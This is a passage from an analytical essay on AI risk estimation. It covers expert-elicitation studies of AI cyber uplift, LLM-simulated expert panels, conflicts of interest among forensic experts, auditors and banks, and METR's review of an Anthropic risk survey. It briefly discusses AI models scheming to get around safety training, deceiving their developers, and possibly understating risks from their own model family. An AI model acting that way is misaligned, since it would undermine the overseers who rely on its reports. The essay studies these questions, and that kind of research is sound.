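*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an early pilot with cybersecurity experts. In the pilot's scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large American company, installs malware and steals data or money. The experts estimated only the chance that the group manages to create the malware. They were given a starting figure of 25% without AI, which came from professional forecasters in another study. The experts then saw five tasks from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of these in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each task, the experts estimated the chance of success again, assuming that the task was the hardest one the group's AI model could solve.

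The pilot ran the IDEA protocol quickly. Experts had seven and a half minutes to read about a task and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. The organisers invited 20 people, and 11 accepted. Two of them couldn't attend, two left after the first hour, and the organisers excluded two more who misunderstood the question. That left five people's answers for the harder tasks.

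The panel put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40–65% with a model that had mastered the benchmark. Much of the spread in the second estimate came from a disagreement between two discussion groups. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is too messy for puzzle-solving to matter much, and that few criminals know how to use AI well.

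Discussion changed some answers considerably. On the easiest task, one expert in Group B went from 75% to 30%, probably because the discussion cleared up a misunderstanding. On the fourth task, one member of Group A went from 40% to 55% after seeing estimates of 55% and 60% from the others. This change could reflect learning or conformity. Either way, five experts who talk in two groups and end up with two views provide less evidence than five separate opinions would.

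Experts also asked about details the question left out, such as how well the company was defended, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI model could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed to raise their estimate with each task because each was harder than the last. Murray and colleagues offer their curve only as an illustration of the trend. They also argue that building more tasks of this type won't help, since the experts disagreed about what solving them implies for real attacks. Trials that compare people's performance with and without AI would address that disagreement more directly.

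### Scaling up to whole risk models

SaferAI, the organisation behind the pilot, went on to build complete risk models. In its general method, Murray and colleagues ask much the same question but define "can solve" more precisely, to mean that the AI model succeeds at a task more than nine times out of ten. Experts again follow the IDEA protocol, this time with the four-step question format and with superforecasters leading the discussion.

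For the cyber models, Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists to recruit a panel of nine. The panel estimated ten parameters at five levels of AI capability for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert therefore had to supply 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them. Because this can take up to a month of part-time work, the panel covered only one of the nine models.

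The experts varied a lot in how they handled uncertainty. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range, unless they know something the others don't. To measure this, Murray and colleagues correlated the width of each expert's ranges with how far their estimates were from the group average. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently because they ignored the baseline, and another gave the same answer at all five capability levels. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities.

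Some benchmarks were also only weakly related to the parameters they were used to estimate. The panel had to use an AI model's ability to solve Cybench puzzles, some of which involve cryptography, to estimate how AI would affect ransom payments. Many of the experts found this hard, because a model that is better at coding may not be much better at negotiating with a victim.

The baselines came from public data, and one specialist reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, Murray and colleagues gave one specialist twelve probabilities, three of which they had secretly falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three. More projects should copy this test, though it involved only one person and three errors. A reviewer may still accept a plausible wrong number because it is already on the page.

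### Following one parameter

One of the ten parameters in the ransomware model is the number of criminal groups that carry out such attacks. The baseline is ten groups of about ten people each. As a plausibility check, the analysts calculated that each group would collect about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the ransomware business earned at that rate, the total would be about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the company Chainalysis reported for 2024. But the income per person and the total would be the same with 20 groups as with ten, because the number of groups cancels out of the calculation. The check therefore supports the assumed income per criminal but provides no evidence for the figure of ten groups.

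The analysts tied this parameter to BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities, because breaking into a system is an early step that might deter newcomers. The human panel disagreed about whether AI would bring in more groups. Some said the main barrier isn't technical, since the ransomware organisation LockBit required a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. Others thought newcomers could use old open-source ransomware without joining anyone, or that existing groups could turn to small companies.

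The published values for this parameter come from a simulated panel, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five cybersecurity experts. The ranges in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| | No AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every task used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
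| Total damage per year | $102 million | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $102 million is the product of 10 groups, 200 attacks per group, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million per success. The other two totals are the peaks of simulated distributions, so the small difference between $102 million and $103 million doesn't mean AI added almost nothing. The range is more informative. For the AI of October 2025, its upper end is about 200 times its lower end. A regulator with a limit of, say, $500 million a year couldn't tell from this range whether the risk was acceptable.

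The range affects expected damage as well as uncertainty. For quantities, the analysts fit a PERT curve, which has a minimum a, a peak m and a maximum b, and a mean of

(a + 4m + b) ÷ 6

Suppose one expert's curve for the number of groups runs from 3 to 60, with a peak at 12 and a mean of 18.5. If the expert raises the maximum to 120 and keeps the same best guess, the mean becomes 28.5. Expected damage then rises by 54%, because the model multiplies its parameters. If the expert instead gives a range from 8 to 16, the mean falls to 12 and expected damage drops by about a third.

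This second effect seems to have distorted some of the results. In two of the nine models, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, total risk went down when attackers gained access to the AI of the time. The simulated experts attributed this to unreliable AI tools getting in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues also found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which alone lowers the mean. Part of the drop in estimated risk therefore came from how the language model states its uncertainty.

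Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest using the models for comparisons instead, such as finding which step of an attack AI helps most. That is sensible, but the espionage result shows that even the direction of a comparison can depend on how someone filled in the ranges.

### Why researchers turned to simulated experts

Demand for such numbers is growing faster than the supply of people who can provide them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what those methods are. The report draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and several of its authors also worked on SaferAI's models. It describes Bayesian networks, which SaferAI uses to combine its estimates,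 as well suited to attacks with many dependent steps, but lists the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from specialists as one of the main obstacles to using these networks.

For AI misuse, a suitable specialist has to understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur. Murray and colleagues call this "a rare combination of expertise", and the recruitment figures support this. In the pilot, 20 invitations produced five usable sets of answers, and the cyber study had to approach 43 people to get nine. The nine cyber models together need thousands of estimates. A new AI model can also make a finished study out of date. Scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to about 60% in 2025.

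### Fifty simulated forecasters

Barrett and colleagues tested simulated experts on questions with known answers before using them for a safety case. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini in 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. The copies forecast 100 yes-or-no questions posted on the forecasting website Metaculus after the model's training data ended. After each round, every copy received a summary of the others' answers. The process stopped once the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

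Barrett and colleagues report that the simulated panel was better calibrated than Metaculus's human forecasters. They say the comparison was unfair to the simulated panel because the human forecasts came from just before each question closed, sometimes more than six months after the model's information ended. Metaculus also attracts people interested in forecasting. They limit the claim to the questions they selected and call their confidence in the method preliminary.

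A better reason for caution is that good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster can tell which events will happen. The simulated panel gave less extreme probabilities than the humans, which can improve calibration without adding any knowledge. A hundred questions is also a small sample for measuring calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 90% to each of ten independent events, there is a 26% chance that eight or fewer of them happen. GPT-4o-mini was also a small model, and much stronger ones have replaced it, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models forecast.

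The method of combining the answers is also questionable, because it gave more weight to copies that changed their estimates less between rounds, even if they should have changed them more. Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who have been right.

Barrett and colleagues then had the panel estimate the probability that each of eight objections to a cyber safety case was correct, so that a developer could decide which to investigate first. The panel gave 67% to the objection that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down, and 73% to one about criminals' own training data. Seven of the eight answers were between 62% and 73%, which doesn't help a developer much in choosing between those objections. Over ten runs, the answers had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 percentage points, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. Repeatability is useful,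 but a panel that considered almost any plausible-sounding objection about two-thirds likely would also give repeatable answers.

### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested newer models more thoroughly. They hid an AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the other agents' scores. They repeated this for every score on three benchmarks. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 simulated the experts, the estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98. The average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other agents' average score. Two openly available models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, did about as well.

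Lorenz and Fritz then removed information to see what the estimates depended on. Hiding the agents' names made the correlations fall sharply, and on two of the three benchmarks they became negative. Adding a description of the benchmark made hardly any difference. The panels were therefore good at judging which AI agents were stronger, which is useful but quite different from knowing how many criminals would take up ransomware.

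The panels' stated uncertainty was worse than their best guesses. The ranges they called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals. The panels didn't attach a probability to them, so nobody can say exactly how overconfident the panels were. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the usual situation for someone assessing the next AI model.

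Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat three studies of human experts. In the malware pilot, the estimates of Groups A and B differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 12.8. Both models were closer to Group A than Group B was, but this is an easy standard to meet when the two groups disagree so much. SaferAI's own simulated experts had agreed with the more conservative human experts, who doubted that puzzle-solving helps criminals much. The simulated experts in the two projects, which used different language models and prompts, agreed with opposite sides of the human dispute, and neither result helps to settle which side is right.

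Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the ransomware study. The simulated panels were close to the humans on probabilities, but gave much lower estimates of ransom payments. The instructions had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. In both panels, four of the five simulated experts had multiplied these figures and started from about $165,000, although the question was only about victims who pay. After they clarified the question and reran it, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median.

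The best argument for simulated panels is that every answer comes with written reasoning, and an analyst can correct a question and ask it again the same day, whereas a three-round Delphi study with people usually takes three to four months. But if the researchers had not had a human panel to compare with, an answer that was too low by a factor of three might have gone straight into a risk model. Easy repetition is also dangerous, because an analyst who reruns a panel until the answer looks right will get the answer they already believed.

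The third study estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 under high warming, both simulated panels had a median of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. For 2300, one simulated panel's median was 2.6 times the other's. When Lorenz and Fritz gave GPT-5.1 observations published after the original study, its medians fell by 11% to 28%. Updating the human study would have meant bringing the experts back together.

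### Copies of one model share their errors

A panel is more accurate than a single expert mainly because different people make different mistakes. If the errors of n equally good experts all have the same correlation r with each other, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, nine experts are worth about 2.6 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five are worth 1.19 and fifty are worth 1.24. Adding more copies of a language model could therefore make the answer more stable without making it much more accurate.

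Nobody has measured this correlation for AI risk questions, since the true answers are unknown, but Lorenz and Fritz provide some indirect evidence. In the ransomware study, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role on two models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, while the difference between models fell only to 4.4. A panel of five roles on one model therefore behaves much like one expert, and its final agreement is almost no evidence that the estimate is reliable. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and at disagreement between models from different companies.

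Mixing models from several companies takes little effort and should reduce shared errors, but it won't remove all of them, because these companies train their models on much of the same text. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 misread the ransom question in the same way. They also gave nearly the same sea-level estimate for 2050, which differed from the human experts' estimate, although the experts may turn out to be wrong.

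Human experts share errors too, as did the biosecurity experts who wrongly thought AI was years away from matching virologists. But a researcher who recruits nine people from different organisations has some reason to expect them to make different mistakes, and can see from their first answers how much they disagree. The simulated experts in Murray and colleagues' study varied less than the human panel. Unlike the human panel, they did not become more uncertain about more capable AI, and they sometimes estimated a smaller effect for a more capable model than for a less capable one.

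These differences had a large effect on the results. The simulated panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound in the ransomware total, which multiplies three such quantities. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases the risk was in places more than ten times the simulated panel's, so a developer who replaced people with a language model would, in this case, have reported a far smaller risk.

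The language models that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed gave a higher chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 than LEAP's experts did. Language models can therefore give lower estimates than human experts for one AI risk and higher estimates for another, so no simple correction would fix the discrepancy.

### Asking a model about its own family

Researchers who use a language model to assess AI risk may be asking it about itself. In SaferAI's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the role of the experts, and its score on Cybench helped define the "best AI of October 2025". The model was in effect estimating how much harm criminals could do with an AI model about as capable as itself, and its estimates were lower than those of the human experts.

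The simulated panel in Barrett and colleagues showed a similar pattern. The objection that AI models might scheme and get around their safety training received 19%. The other seven objections, which mostly concerned the failings of developers, evaluators and criminals, all received more than 60%.

Other explanations are more likely than favouritism for both results. There was little evidence of scheming when GPT-4o-mini was trained, and many human experts would also have given a low figure. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cautious estimates could come from uncertainty about whether puzzles predict real attacks, which some human experts shared. Claude Opus 4.1, from the same company, gave higher risk estimates than either human group in the malware pilot, so there is no consistent sign that Anthropic's models understate the danger. Still, developers train their models to talk about AI risk in particular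 ways, and that training could affect the numbers without any intention to deceive.

Researchers could easily test for this by asking models from several companies the same question about one company's model, then changing only the name of that model to see whether the estimates change. The hidden-score test would also work, since the agents on those benchmarks run on models from competing companies, but it would only show whether a language model misjudges the abilities of related models. A model could predict those abilities perfectly and still underestimate how likely related models are to misbehave, and researchers have no correct answers to check those estimates against.

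For now, simulated experts are most useful where a mistake is easy to catch. An analyst can use them to find ambiguous questions before taking up specialists' time, or to fill in hundreds of minor parameters and see which ones affect the total. Human experts can then concentrate on the few parameters that do. In SaferAI's models, these would probably include the numbers of attackers and attacks, where human experts and language models disagreed most.

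## What a stake in the answer does to expert estimates

The Shuttle managers who put the risk of losing a vehicle at 1 in 100,000 had reasons to want a low figure, but the accident record can't show whether those reasons produced the estimate. Controlled experiments and bank records give better evidence of how a stake affects people's estimates.

A motivated prior is skewed towards the answer the expert has a stake in. In deliberate shading, the expert believes one number and reports another. In unconscious bias, the stake leads the expert to sincerely believe the convenient number. In selection, the expert believed that number all along and got the job partly for that reason. Penalties for lying might stop deliberate shading, but they won't correct someone who thinks they are being honest. The remedy for selection is to choose different experts.

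### Forensic experts who scored the same files

American courts ask psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous a sex offender is likely to be. In real cases, the prosecution's experts tend to give higher risk scores than the defence's. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, point out that this could be because lawyers hire experts who already agree with them.

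Murrie and his colleagues tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic experts, who thought they were working on a real legal case, to score offenders' files. A lawyer told some that he worked for the prosecution and others that he worked for the defence, but everyone scored the same files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, he spent only 15 minutes with them, and only four of the 108 guessed that the case wasn't real.

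On a psychopathy checklist where a score of 30 or more usually signals danger, the prosecution's experts scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. Across all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in less than 3% of pairs. The largest difference between the sides on either of the two scales the experts used was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time.

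Because the researchers assigned the sides at random, selection can't explain the difference. The scores alone don't show whether the experts shaded them deliberately. When the researchers sent the experts the results, public employees thought private practitioners were the ones at risk of bias, and older experts blamed younger ones. That suggests unconscious bias, although someone who had shaded a score on purpose might also blame others. UVA Health's *Bias in the courtroom* (2013) adds that some of the experts showed no bias.

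The effect doesn't always appear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to judge a child's allegation of sexual abuse. Participants gave similar credibility ratings whichever side had supposedly hired them, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the allegation more than those working for the alleged victim's side did. Half the participants used a structured method of comparing each piece of evidence with several hypotheses, which made no significant difference. The study could easily have missed a small effect, since it was designed to detect medium-sized ones.

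Experts also choose which side they will work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Nine per cent would take capital cases for the defence but not the prosecution, none would do the reverse, and another 20% would refuse capital cases altogether. Both the 9% and the 20% opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. The experts available for capital cases are therefore not a fair sample of the profession, even before lawyers choose among them. Neal asked only about willingness, so her survey doesn't show how much selection changes the opinions that courts hear.

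An expert can also favour one side without changing a score. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises research on how experts report the results of a simple risk scale. Experts who usually worked for the prosecution were more likely to compare an offender with a high-risk group, which makes the same score look worse. Someone who bases a prior on the record of similar systems also has to choose a comparison group. A developer could count every past failure honestly and still get a low figure by choosing a safer group.

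### Auditors and agents who were paid to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five cases in which accounting rules had no clear answer. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The difference is modest, but the client was imaginary and the auditors had reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had collapsed in a scandal.

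A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased estimates. In it, 112 members of the public, in groups of four, acted out the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a private valuation. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors. The panel's value was $14 million, while the sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and the buyers' agents $9.8 million.

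If the agents had only been slanting their advice to please their clients, the two groups' private valuations should have been about the same. The result therefore suggests unconscious bias, although $3 is a small reward and some agents may have wanted to stay consistent with what they had just told their clients. The agents realised that their role had influenced them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, when they were $4.2 million below the panel.

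Agents on a flat fee were biased too, and the method of payment made no significant difference. Each payment scheme had only about 19 agents, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an evaluator is impartial just because its fee doesn't depend on the result.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Under the international Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own models, if supervisors approved them, to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital.

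Because the banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, one bank's capital requirement for a firm's loan could depend on its estimate of the firm's default risk while another bank's did not. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) compares such estimates for the same firm in the same year. The estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the requirement, which reduced the required capital by about 12.5% to 17.5%. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%, according to the paper.

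The banks reported less risk for loans under the new system than for their other loans, yet charged higher interest on them. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew the loans were risky. The underestimates were also largest where banks had most to gain, such as when they were short of capital. This is stronger evidence of deliberate shading than either the forensic or the auditing experiment provides.

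The banks underestimated risk most on loans made after the reform, so they were not simply lowering their estimates when existing loans moved to the new system. This can happen without anyone reporting a number they disbelieve, if a bank's staff keep the models that give convenient answers and lend more to borrowers whose risk those models underestimate. The people who set interest rates may have information that the risk model leaves out.

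Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied large loans that several banks in the United States had made jointly. Fifteen banks reported estimates of the borrowers' chances of default, and banks with less capital tended to report lower chances. The gap between low-capital and high-capital banks could reach one percentage point. For a typical loan, that could change both the amount the bank has to count as at risk and the capital it has to hold by 33%.

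Banks with little capital might just be less cautious by nature, so Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank. The link between low capital and low estimates remained. However, they compared the banks with each other, not with actual defaults, so their results don't show which bank was right. A Federal Reserve Board study found less of a pattern. Nine banks' estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were consistently above or consistently below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, attributes some of the disagreement between lenders to different models and private information. Two assessors of the same AI model could likewise disagree for honest reasons.

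### A floor under the banks' results

Regulators let banks keep their models but limited how much a bank could gain from them. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international rules, agreed on an "output floor". A bank calculates its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) with both its own models and the regulators' standard method, and the total it uses cannot be lower than 72.5% of the standard result.

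Suppose the standard method gives €100 billion. A bank whose models give €60 billion has to use the floor of €72.5 billion, while one whose models give €80 billion can use that figure. The regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone was biased, or even find the error. But the floor also penalises a bank whose loans really are unusually safe, and it does nothing about a bank that lowers its estimate from €95 billion to €80 billion. It also requires a reasonable standard method, which AI risk assessment lacks.

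### Disclosing the conflict

A cheaper remedy is to make experts disclose their interests so that readers can allow for them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can make the advice worse. In their experiment, advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to estimators, who saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Estimators always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the estimator guessed high. The jars held $18.16 on average. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the results for the 147 students who took part:

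| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Gap between advice and the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| High estimates, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High estimates, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Advisers also earned money for accurate private estimates, so the last column measures fairly directly how much they deliberately shaded their advice. That amount more than doubled when the estimators knew about the conflict of interest. Cain and his co-authors suggest that advisers exaggerated to make up for the scepticism they expected, or felt less guilty because the estimators had been warned. People who receive such advice generally don't discount it enough.

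Later tests have given mixed results. A direct replication of a follow-up experiment, which used house prices, again found that disclosure made advisers more biased, but disclosure made them less biased in some other settings. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. Cain has a stake in this dispute because he co-authored the original experiment. Medical Xpress' *Nothing to declare* (2014) reports a more encouraging result, that having to disclose conflicts leads advisers to avoid them. But a developer assessing its own model can't avoid its conflict the way a doctor can by turning down a drug company's gifts.

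The effect of disclosing a stake also depends on who discloses it. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes experiments in which advisers earned a reward if another person chose the worse of two lotteries. Disclosing the reward raised the share of people who followed the bad advice from 52% to 81%. People trusted the advice less after the disclosure, but followed it because they felt awkward about refusing. In a further experiment, 84% complied when the adviser disclosed the reward in person, compared with 52% when the information came from a third party. Someone reading a safety report alone would feel less of this pressure than a government official who negotiates with the company's staff.

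### Who has a stake in estimates of AI risk

Almost everyone who estimates AI risk professionally has something to gain or lose from the answer, and some of these incentives favor higher estimates while others favor lower ones.

| Who makes the estimate | Reasons to prefer a low figure | Reasons to prefer a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Earlier release, fewer restrictions | Makes the product look powerful; supports rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
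| Outside evaluators | Continued access to unreleased models | Alarming results attract attention and funding |
| Safety organisations | Fear of looking alarmist to governments and companies | Donors who fund them because they think the danger is serious |
| Critics who call the danger exaggerated | A reputation built on that view | Few |

These incentives don't prove that anyone's estimate has been influenced by them. A developer's low estimate may be right, and so may a safety organisation's high one. But a reader who discounts the developer's figure because the developer has products to sell should also ask what the safety organisation would lose if the danger turned out to be small.

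Developers have the largest financial stake, and they write their own risk reports. A company can gain by presenting its AI as both powerful and safe, so its alarming statements about capabilities are not good evidence that it is being frank about its safeguards.

Evaluators look more independent, but a developer can refuse them access next time. Financial auditors have a similar problem because the companies they audit are also their customers. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far such conflicts have compromised them. An evaluator might never change a finding and still become a little more willing, with each project, to accept the developer's explanation of a worrying result.

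Selection probably affects estimates on all sides. People who think building advanced AI is reckless are unlikely to join a company that builds it, and people who think the danger is imaginary rarely join an organisation set up to prevent it. If so, the answers to a survey of either group would mostly reflect who chose to work there, even if everyone answered honestly.

### What carries over to AI

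The sizes of these biases don't carry over to estimates of AI risk, so it would be a mistake to raise a developer's estimate by a third because German banks' estimates were about a quarter too low. The forensic experts had identical files, the agents had a panel's valuation to aim at, and the banks had records of who defaulted. There are no comparable records for AI catastrophes. Even with default records, a bias can be hard to detect. If a borrower's true chance of default is 0.38% a year and a bank reports 0.28%, an analyst needs roughly 19,000 independent loan-years for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

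The studies suggest that bias grows when experts have more freedom. Otzipka and Volbert note that which side hired the forensic experts affected scores on the psychopathy checklist more than scores on the other, more standardised scale. Behn and colleagues found more bias where the rules let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves, and Plosser and Santos found it mainly in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. An estimate of how likely an AI model is to deceive its developer leaves even more to judgment than any of these, so the bias could be larger, although nobody has measured it.

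Small biases also compound when probabilities are multiplied, so a reviewer who checks each step separately might find them all reasonable even if the final figure is far too low.

Researchers could repeat the forensic experiment with AI specialists without waiting for a catastrophe. They could give all the specialists the same evidence about a model, tell a random half that the developer had hired them and the other half that a regulator had, and compare their estimates. A consistent difference would show that the client had affected the estimates, but not which half was closer to the truth.

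## How AI developers have judged the risk of their own models

Without an experiment like that, the best evidence about how AI developers judge their own models comes from the assessments they publish. These resemble case reports in medicine. Each covers one company and a few models and has no comparison group, and it may never become clear whether the rating was right. The assessments can show how a company's staff arrived at a rating, but not how much the company's interests affected it.

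Anthropic's assessments are the easiest to examine, because METR has reviewed several of them. The company plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only by its own staff, and takes the company's safeguards into account. For each risk, Anthropic rates both how much its models add to the risk from other developers and how large the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

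### A survey of 16 employees

One of the risks in the February 2026 report is that AI models could automate research and greatly speed it up. This could upset the balance of power between countries or, if the models had dangerous goals of their own, lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk "very low". Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, had scored near the maximum on most of the company's tests of independent work, so those tests could no longer do much to rule out this risk. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

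METR later saw the questions and discusses them in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The most important question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the tools around it, Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 in 1,000 had to give the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

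Eleven people chose that answer at first. Anthropic then messaged the other five directly. It reported that they either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly said that the model didn't meet it. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

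Contacting only the people who gave worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. Suppose four of the 16 really thought the chance was above 50%, and everyone had a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the wrong answer. On average, 5.6 people would initially give a worrying answer. If the messages cleared up every misunderstanding, 3.2 would remain instead of four, because nobody would contact the 0.8 people who had wrongly given a reassuring answer. That is closer to four than 5.6 is, so following up made sense, but Anthropic should have contacted all 16.

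People may also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer when talking to a colleague than when filling in a form. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The wording of the survey pointed towards the same answer. The survey, titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", began by explaining that it was a main input for ruling ASL-4 out or in. (ASL-4 is one of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which call for stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous.) The question about replacing a researcher was in a table of capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so employees could read what their employer expected before they answered. In O'Hagan's census exercise, merely changing the order in which people saw two numbers shifted their estimates.

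The 16 respondents were a sensible choice because they know what an entry-level researcher at Anthropic does. METR nevertheless doubts that they could judge the matter accurately, partly because developers in its own productivity trial misjudged whether AI was speeding them up. It especially doubts that people can guess the most anyone could achieve with a model they have used only briefly.

### From the survey to "very low"

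Sixteen answers of "below 50%" would show only that the staff thought the model probably couldn't do the job. To conclude that the risk of catastrophe was very low, Anthropic needed two more assumptions. The first was that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research, and so could serve as an early warning. METR thinks this is probably right but found no explicit argument for it. The second was that the danger would stay low until AI could do all the work. METR disagreed, because progress could speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

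Anthropic also words its judgment more confidently in the summary than in the detailed section. In the detailed section, it says Opus 4.6 is "not at (or very close to)" the point of fully automating research, and that this is enough to consider the risk low. In the summary, it says the model is "far from" that point and the risk is "very low".

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. It identified five main claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind three. With only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic privately supplied more evidence, including examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 makes, which helped but was not enough. METR's own tests of the model persuaded it, along with the months of public use that had passed without a credible report of Opus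 4.6 automating any dangerous field.

That is good evidence, but the months of public use came after the release. When Anthropic was deciding whether to release the model, it had the survey and its internal data. METR had seen much of that data and still wanted outside evidence. Even if the rating was right, it may have been little more than an informed prior.

On 25 March, METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements. In May it published two versions of its review, one of the report as it stood on 27 April and one that assumed Anthropic would make two corrections. METR expected Anthropic to state that one participant had never directly answered, and to restore the word "modest" to its description of the improvements to the model's tools. Omitting that word made the survey seem to rule out slightly more than it had. METR recommends that readers use the version that reviews the 27 April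 report.

The table heading, the one-sided follow-up, the missing answer and the missing word all made the model look less capable. If such mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all four would favour the reassuring answer only one time in 16. This fits a motivated prior, but METR was checking a reassuring conclusion and would have been more likely to notice mistakes that favoured it.

### The priors in the February report

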